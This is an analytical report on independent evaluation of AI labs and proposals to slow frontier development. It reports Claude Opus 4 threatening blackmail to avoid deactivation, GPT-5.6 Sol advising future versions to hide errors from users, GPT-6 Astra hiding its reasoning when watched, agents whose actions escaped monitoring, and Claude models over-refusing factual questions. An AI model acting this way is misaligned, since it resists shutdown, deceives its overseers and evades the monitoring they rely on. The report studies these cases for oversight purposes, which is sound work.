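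Goodfire is closer to a contractor helping OpenAI debug its models. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it inspects has a conflict of interest.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the Accord. Earlier in the year, Google and Meta had taken part in METR's examination of the most capable internal models at four companies. METR designed it to assess whole companies and to be repeated periodically, independently of product launches. Repeated assessments could reveal that a company's precautions had weakened between releases.

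### When rivals do the testing

OpenAI and Anthropic tried another form of inspection in 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic looked for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried it more, because they were too willing to cooperate with simulated requests for dangerous help. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter.

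OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In one set of factual tests, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Which behavior is safer depends on the use. In a hospital, a refusal is better than a wrong dose, but a refusal may be useless to a student.

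Anthropic's finding about o3 is some of the best evidence from the exercise, because a company has no commercial reason to exaggerate how well a rival's model behaves. The other comparisons are harder to interpret because each company designed its own tests and had probably already worked to improve its own models' results on similar ones. The tests covered only models already available to customers. Neither company could check how the other trained its models, monitored unreleased ones or enforced its own rules, and the incidents of 2026 arose largely in those areas.

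Musk has proposed that competitors review one another's models before release. This would let a developer fix a fault before it reached the public, but it would also show a rival how strong the model was and roughly when it would launch. A reviewer that could delay the launch would gain by working slowly, so a workable scheme would need a fixed deadline and a neutral party to decide what to do about the findings.

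Developers already quarrel over this kind of access. In August 2025 Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude for anything except evaluation and safety work. According to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard industry practice. A test of how vulnerable a model is to attack can also show how well it writes code. In some models of AI races, companies also take more risks once they learn that they are evenly matched, so reviewers would do better to report faults without ranking the AI models' overall strength.

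An outside evaluator that works at both companies could avoid some of these problems. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. It later spent three weeks with Redwood Research doing the same at OpenAI, and it found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The two exercises don't show which company had better monitoring, because one researcher did the first and two did the second, and they tested different systems four months apart. But METR could repeat the exercises with equal staff, time and access, and publish the number of serious weaknesses at each company.

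To stop leaks, the companies and evaluators have considered barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to compare the companies. Separate teams could still make the comparison by following the same written procedure, but they would have to judge severity in the same way without discussing what they had seen.

### What the Accord and the laws require

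The agreements described so far depend on each company's consent. The White House Accord is also voluntary, but California and the European Union have legal powers over developers.

| | Who checks the company | What it has to disclose | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Independent evaluators, under no common procedure | Left open | No legal penalty |
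| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Mainly the company itself | To the public, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; to the state, serious incidents | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The company; the EU's AI Office can also test models or appoint experts | Mostly to the AI Office, including serious incidents | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model |

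The one-page Accord includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't say how evaluators should carry out their reviews. Trump calls the Accord "morally binding", but a company could satisfy its wording with a short visit from an evaluator that it chose and could silence. At present the Accord's main value is that critics can ask six companies what they have done to keep their word.

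California's law requires large frontier developers to say how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives outsiders a reason to take published safety claims more seriously. However, the maximum fine of $1 million is small for a leading developer. At the revenue rate Parekh reported for Anthropic in November, the company took in that much about every six and a half minutes.

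The same revenue would allow an EU fine of around $2.4 billion. The EU can also inspect a model without being invited, and its AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. But the public sees little of what developers send to the AI Office, so outsiders would have to judge the inspectors mainly by their actions.

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for this kind of comparison. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. By this report's own rough reading, the Accord doesn't yet guarantee even the lowest level. California's law requires disclosure, which an auditor could use but isn't itself an audit. OpenAI's pilots are near the bottom of the scale because they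 are short and narrow.

METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, with wider access and fewer restrictions on publishing. But it is still far from the highest level, because six people who are there by invitation would struggle to uncover a deliberate deception. The EU could reach a higher level than any of the voluntary schemes if the AI Office had enough skilled staff and used its powers regularly.

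Evaluators have also begun to write standards for themselves. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Consistent reporting makes evaluations easier to compare, but the standard gives evaluators no power to demand better conditions.

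### What inspection can settle

Inspectors can disprove a safety claim more easily than they can prove one. METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, which was enough to show that the monitoring had a serious gap. If they had found nothing, the gap might still have been there. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. They had also tested the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. A report on a system that changes so fast should give a date after which readers should no longer rely on its findings.

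Establishing how a model tends to behave is much harder. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that tests for scheming (secretly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend) often relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led people to exaggerated conclusions. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid deactivation. The researchers had deliberately closed off its other options, so the experiment showed that the model could make such a threat, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

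Embedded evaluators can supplement such tests with records of ordinary use. One of Apollo's four questions is whether models have tried to subvert their controls while working inside OpenAI. But a model that is good at hiding what it does may leave misleading records. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An evaluator that relies on the model's own account of its work could miss the worst cases.

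Inspection is much better at establishing what a company did. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's schedules could confirm when the company had planned to begin pre-training its next model, when it began and what its safety staff did in between. The evaluator could also check logs to see whether anyone used a new model for capability research during the 14-day wait. These checks would answer the objection that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it gave anything up.

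Inspection couldn't show what executives would do under greater pressure, or what would have happened if their company had moved more slowly. With permission from both Anthropic and OpenAI, an evaluator could at most check whether Anthropic's forecast of OpenAI's next release matched OpenAI's internal plan.

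## Shared limits on the pace of development

Evaluators working inside several companies could check whether each kept to a limit on how fast it advances, but the companies or a government would first have to agree on that limit.

A fishing quota shows what a shared limit involves. It needs a measure (tonnes of fish landed), a threshold (the quota), a condition for raising it (a survey showing that the stock has recovered), a way to detect breaches (inspectors at the ports) and a response to boats that ignore the quota (a ban on selling their catch).

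In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, Scientific American reported. The company gave few specifics, but said the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Two more detailed proposals followed in November. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a ceiling for their models, and Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait before they use a new model to help build its successor. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference is whether companies or legislators decide.

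| | OpenAI's ceiling | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Log-perplexity, alongside other tests | Days before a much more capable model may help build the next |
| Threshold | No figure yet | 60 to 90 days |
| Condition for going further | A concrete advance in monitoring AI | The wait ends and no agency extends it |
| Detection | No method named | Evaluators inside each company |
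| Response to those who stay out | None named | The law binds American companies; export controls restrain China |

### A ceiling on log-perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

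Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30, so the log-perplexity is 2.30 ÷ 3, or about 0.77. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI lists several scores and describes what the models could do at each. The middle column below converts each score into the typical probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

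| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a recent model) | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last of these ranges, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit and milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he didn't name the first limit or a date for it.

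A ceiling based on log-perplexity has a practical advantage over one based on dangerous abilities, because developers can measure log-perplexity throughout pre-training and stop before they reach the limit. They often discover an ability only after they have built the model.

His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The need for one is fairly clear. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading it. About half the time, it also correctly identified that it was being tested. But "a successor" is still too vague to check. A usable condition might require a new monitor to catch all of 300 acts of sabotage that an evaluator had hidden in a model's ordinary work. That would give 95% confidence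 that the monitor missed fewer than 1% of similar acts, though it wouldn't show much about kinds of sabotage the evaluator hadn't imagined.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman gave the proposal a wider purpose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. They think the condition for passing the first threshold should concern how well people can monitor models.

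A limit on AI set relative to human ability would need a test other than log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models did this better than people, so by this measure AI passed humans years ago.

### What the number leaves out

Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average error of 0.80 nats per token, while another splits it into 200 tokens with an average error of 0.95. The second model's error per token is higher, but its total error over the passage is lower (190 nats, compared with 200), so it predicted the text better. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes removes this problem. Converted to bits, the first model's error is 0.29 per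 byte and the second's is 0.27.

Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with one of OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman as explaining that Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use the data. Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that the industry would need to measure in bits per byte and use different test data.

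The choice of data matters even more once a ceiling exists. Developers normally want a low score, but a developer near the ceiling would want a high one so it could keep going. It could train its model on less code and more of everything else. The model would then do badly on a test made of OpenAI's code without being less capable overall. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. An evaluator could make such tricks harder by measuring every model on several kinds of secret text and applying the limit to the best result.

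A bigger gap is that the measure covers only pre-training. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly improves its abilities but leaves its log-perplexity unchanged. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A ceiling agreed in 2023 and set slightly below GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4.5, whose main advantage was its size, but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2.

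*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first model assigns 55% probability to the right answer every time, so its top choice is always correct and its log-perplexity is 0.60. The second assigns 95% to the right answer on nine questions and 20% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.21.

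Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of any text is unpredictable. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only 22% if it is 0.40. Pachocki expects that smaller improvements in score will bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so developers would have to set successive limits closer together without knowing how close.

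He acknowledges most of these weaknesses. They count heavily against using log-perplexity alone, but less against using it as one of several limits. Under a combined rule, a developer would have to stop as soon as its model crossed either the perplexity limit or a limit on a test of finished models.

### Whether publishing the scores calms the race

OpenAI acknowledges that its scores give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. The scores show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further improvement in an unreleased model. A rival that had thought it was even with OpenAI might speed up in response, and in some models of development races, developers take more risks when they know one another's positions.

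Microsoft's response could have either effect. Its support makes an agreement more likely, but OpenAI also learned from the score that Microsoft had a base model about as good as one of OpenAI's own from the same year. Microsoft wasn't among the nine developers in Epoch AI's June comparison.

Publishing scores without a limit therefore seems more likely to intensify the race than ease it. With a limit, developers need some assurance that their rivals are below it, but not exact figures. Each could give its scores to an evaluator, who would publish only whether the developer had stayed within the limit.

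Anthropic hadn't published comparable figures by early December. Ajeya Cotra of METR has urged other companies to follow OpenAI's example, and Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic in particular to do so. But he notes that Anthropic's share offering put it in a legally restricted period until 14 December, and that investors might ask why its prospectus had omitted the numbers. Anthropic's silence before that date is therefore only weak evidence that it opposes a common measure.

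### A legal wait before the next model

Amodei's waiting period targets the feedback loop in which each AI system speeds up work on the next. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. People would have 60 to 90 days to study a new model before it could help build a better one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days.

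The effect depends on how much each model speeds up research. In this made-up example, building a model takes 120 days at today's speed, and each new model doubles that speed once staff can use it for research. While a new model is waiting, researchers use the best model whose wait is over. The table shows the day each model would be ready.

| Wait | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
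|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 180 | 210 | 225 | 233 |
| 14 days | 120 | 187 | 224 | 246 | 261 |
| 60 days | 120 | 210 | 270 | 300 | 330 |
| 90 days | 120 | 225 | 285 | 330 | 360 |

Without a wait, the fifth model arrives 113 days after the first. A 90-day wait extends that to 240 days, while a 14-day wait adds only about four weeks. If each model instead made research 10% faster, even a 90-day wait would delay the next model by only about eight days. The rule therefore slows development more when AI contributes more to research.

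A waiting period does not set a cap. Even with a 90-day wait, the fifth model arrives only 30 days after the fourth, and later gaps would be even shorter. The agency would have to keep extending the wait, or lawmakers would have to combine it with a ceiling.

A limit on public releases wouldn't affect this loop, because companies can keep using the models they withhold. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk supported pacing but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

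The law would also have to say when the waiting period starts. If it started when training ended, a developer could keep training for months while its staff used unfinished versions for research. The developer could also release many small upgrades and argue that none was large enough to require a wait. Lawmakers could close both gaps by requiring a new wait whenever a version, finished or not, scored a set amount higher than the last one cleared for research.

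### Safety research or capability research?

Anthropic exempts safety work from its own waiting period because people need to study a new model before they rely on it. But much research serves both safety and capability. If a fault in a training exercise lets a model earn rewards by cheating, fixing it makes the model more honest and also more capable, because the model now has to learn the real task. Research into how a model stores facts may help people detect lies, but it may also suggest a more efficient design.

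Asking researchers what they intend won't settle such cases, since almost anyone could describe a project as safety work. A rule about who receives the results would be easier to enforce. Under it, safety staff could use the new model immediately, but the team building its successor couldn't see the safety staff's results until the wait was over. An evaluator could make exceptions for urgent faults.

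To find breaches, an evaluator would need a log of every job that used the new model. If 1% of the jobs broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would include at least one 95% of the time. Sampling wouldn't help much if a researcher learned a single valuable trick from the model during permitted work and remembered it. Staff could report such cases, so a law would need to protect them from retaliation.

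Amodei writes in his essay, as Tech Trenches quotes it, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". This is a strong argument for having an evaluator make the final decision on what counts as safety research, because a company that made that decision itself could fully comply with the rule and still use its best model for most of the research that matters.

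### Limits on computing power

The older proposal is to limit the resources that go into a model. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It said tracking computing power and energy use could help make this workable.

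Computing power is easy to define. If each of the 100,000 processors that reportedly trained Astra did a quadrillion useful operations a second for 100 days, the run took about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU already applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't forbid developers from exceeding that number.

A fixed cap on operations becomes looser as methods improve. Suppose researchers find ways each year to get the same result with a third of the computing power. After two years, a developer that obeyed the cap could build a model that would originally have needed nine times the computing power the cap allows. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers a limit based on perplexity for this reason, since more efficient use of computing power seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. But a cap on operations can include the computing power used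 to teach a model to reason, which perplexity does not capture, so the two limits would work better together than either would alone.

Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors might enforce a computing limit in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). His scheme has three parts:

1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough information about its training runs to show inspectors how it produced those weights.
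3. Governments track sales of chips, so that nobody can secretly collect enough for a large run.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 100,000 of a country's 2 million chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the sample is useful only if the register of chips is complete and nobody has tampered with the records. Many chips already in use would also need new software or extra equipment.

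Measuring electricity alone wouldn't be enough to detect a large training run. At about 1.5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, a run the size of Astra's would draw 150 megawatts. That is 8% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2025, so a large company could hide such a run among its ordinary work. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to spot, because models spend most of it generating text, as they do when serving customers.

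Export policy may provide some of the groundwork. Amodei supports three American bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Mowshowitz. As introduced in 2025, one of them, the Chip Security Act, would have required exported chips to be able to verify their location. Inspectors need to find a chip before they can check what it is computing, which its location alone doesn't reveal.

The employees' petition of July 2026 called for government support for tools to slow automated AI research. It set no limit, but it shows that many of the people who would have to obey a limit want one to be possible. These tools could take years to build, so work on them needn't wait for agreement about when to use them.

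### Competition law

American competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a pacing agreement risks breaking this law, because a court could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. There is good reason for suspicion, since agreements to slow a technology can harm the public. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution, and the carmakers settled by agreeing not to conspire in this way.

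AI developers would be taking a large risk if they relied on a court to accept their argument that their agreement protects the public. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial and thinks companies may need government help or a new exemption. It also warns that company directors have duties to shareholders, who might object to a voluntary slowdown.

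In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Miller's (2026) *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* reported that he asked for a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits. He wanted only limited exemptions, for cooperation on safety.

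A narrow antitrust exemption could let companies agree on tests, ceilings and waiting periods while still forbidding them to discuss prices, customers or launch dates. Officials could attend the meetings and publish the result. Without an exemption, companies can still publish their own scores or independently promise to stop at a certain level. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals.

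### Developers and governments that stay out

According to Freedom Bunker, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg responded to the September proposal by telling developers to police themselves without asking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. The outlet is hostile to Anthropic, but the releases it lists help show why a voluntary limit would be hard to maintain. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Chinese developers released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month.

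A ceiling disadvantages the leaders most, because it stops them first and lets everyone else catch up. If the leading American companies stopped at the ceiling, a Chinese developer seven months behind and moving at the Americans' earlier pace would reach it about seven months later. The Americans would have that long to reach the monitoring milestone or persuade China to join. If a developer outside the agreement published the weights of a model beyond the ceiling, anyone could download it.

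The waiting period would shrink the lead more slowly. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait delays the second model by 45 days and the fifth by just over four months. If a Chinese developer got equal help from AI and didn't have to wait, the United States would lose more than half of a seven-month lead over five generations. If AI helped less, the loss would be much smaller.

Amodei's answer is to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips, protecting models from theft, and stopping unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains its model on another's outputs. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but Amodei's measures would have to lengthen the lead considerably to allow a halt of a year or more.

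China could also accept limits of its own. Anthropic's June comparison with missile treaties is partly encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union did destroy their intermediate-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and the United States left the treaty requiring this in 2019 after accusing Russia of secretly breaking it. Amodei says that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may build some trust but doesn't limit AI development.

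Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Each can cite the other's attitude as a reason for its own.

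The American government's refusal is the more immediate obstacle. Without the government, companies can't get an exemption from competition law, and nobody can compel developers that refuse to join. Amodei has said that regulation is the most effective way to pace development because it also covers unwilling developers. But according to Tech Trenches, his speed limit had no bill text, sponsor or congressional committee behind it by the end of November.

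### Whether limits protect the leaders

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* complains, much as David Sacks does, that only rich, established companies could meet the requirements. Tests, evaluators and a wait of up to 90 days cost a newcomer about as much as they cost Anthropic, but the newcomer has far less money.

How serious this is depends on whom the rules cover. Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, who already spend enormous sums on training. A $50 million compliance bill would add 1% to a $5 billion budget but would ruin a startup with $100 million, so lawmakers would have to keep the threshold high enough to exempt such firms. A ceiling on capability also hurts the technical leader more than its followers. But the leaders could still benefit as a group, because they would keep their customers and data centres while nobody was allowed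 to overtake them with a better model.

Critics also question who would do the inspecting. The American Conservative notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic despite this connection. But an American rule that could stop Google or xAI from training a model would need evaluators whom those companies had no reason to suspect of favouring a rival. A government agency could choose the evaluators and exclude anyone with close ties to a developer.

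An administration might use an agency's power to block AI models to punish a company it disliked. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei's outline would require a defined administrative process before the government could block a model. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would make abuse harder.

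Some of what Amodei asks for would make life harder for Anthropic. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October and was much friendlier to developers. Tech Trenches reports that it would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could have halted a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the language on state laws. The next draft will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants than either essay.
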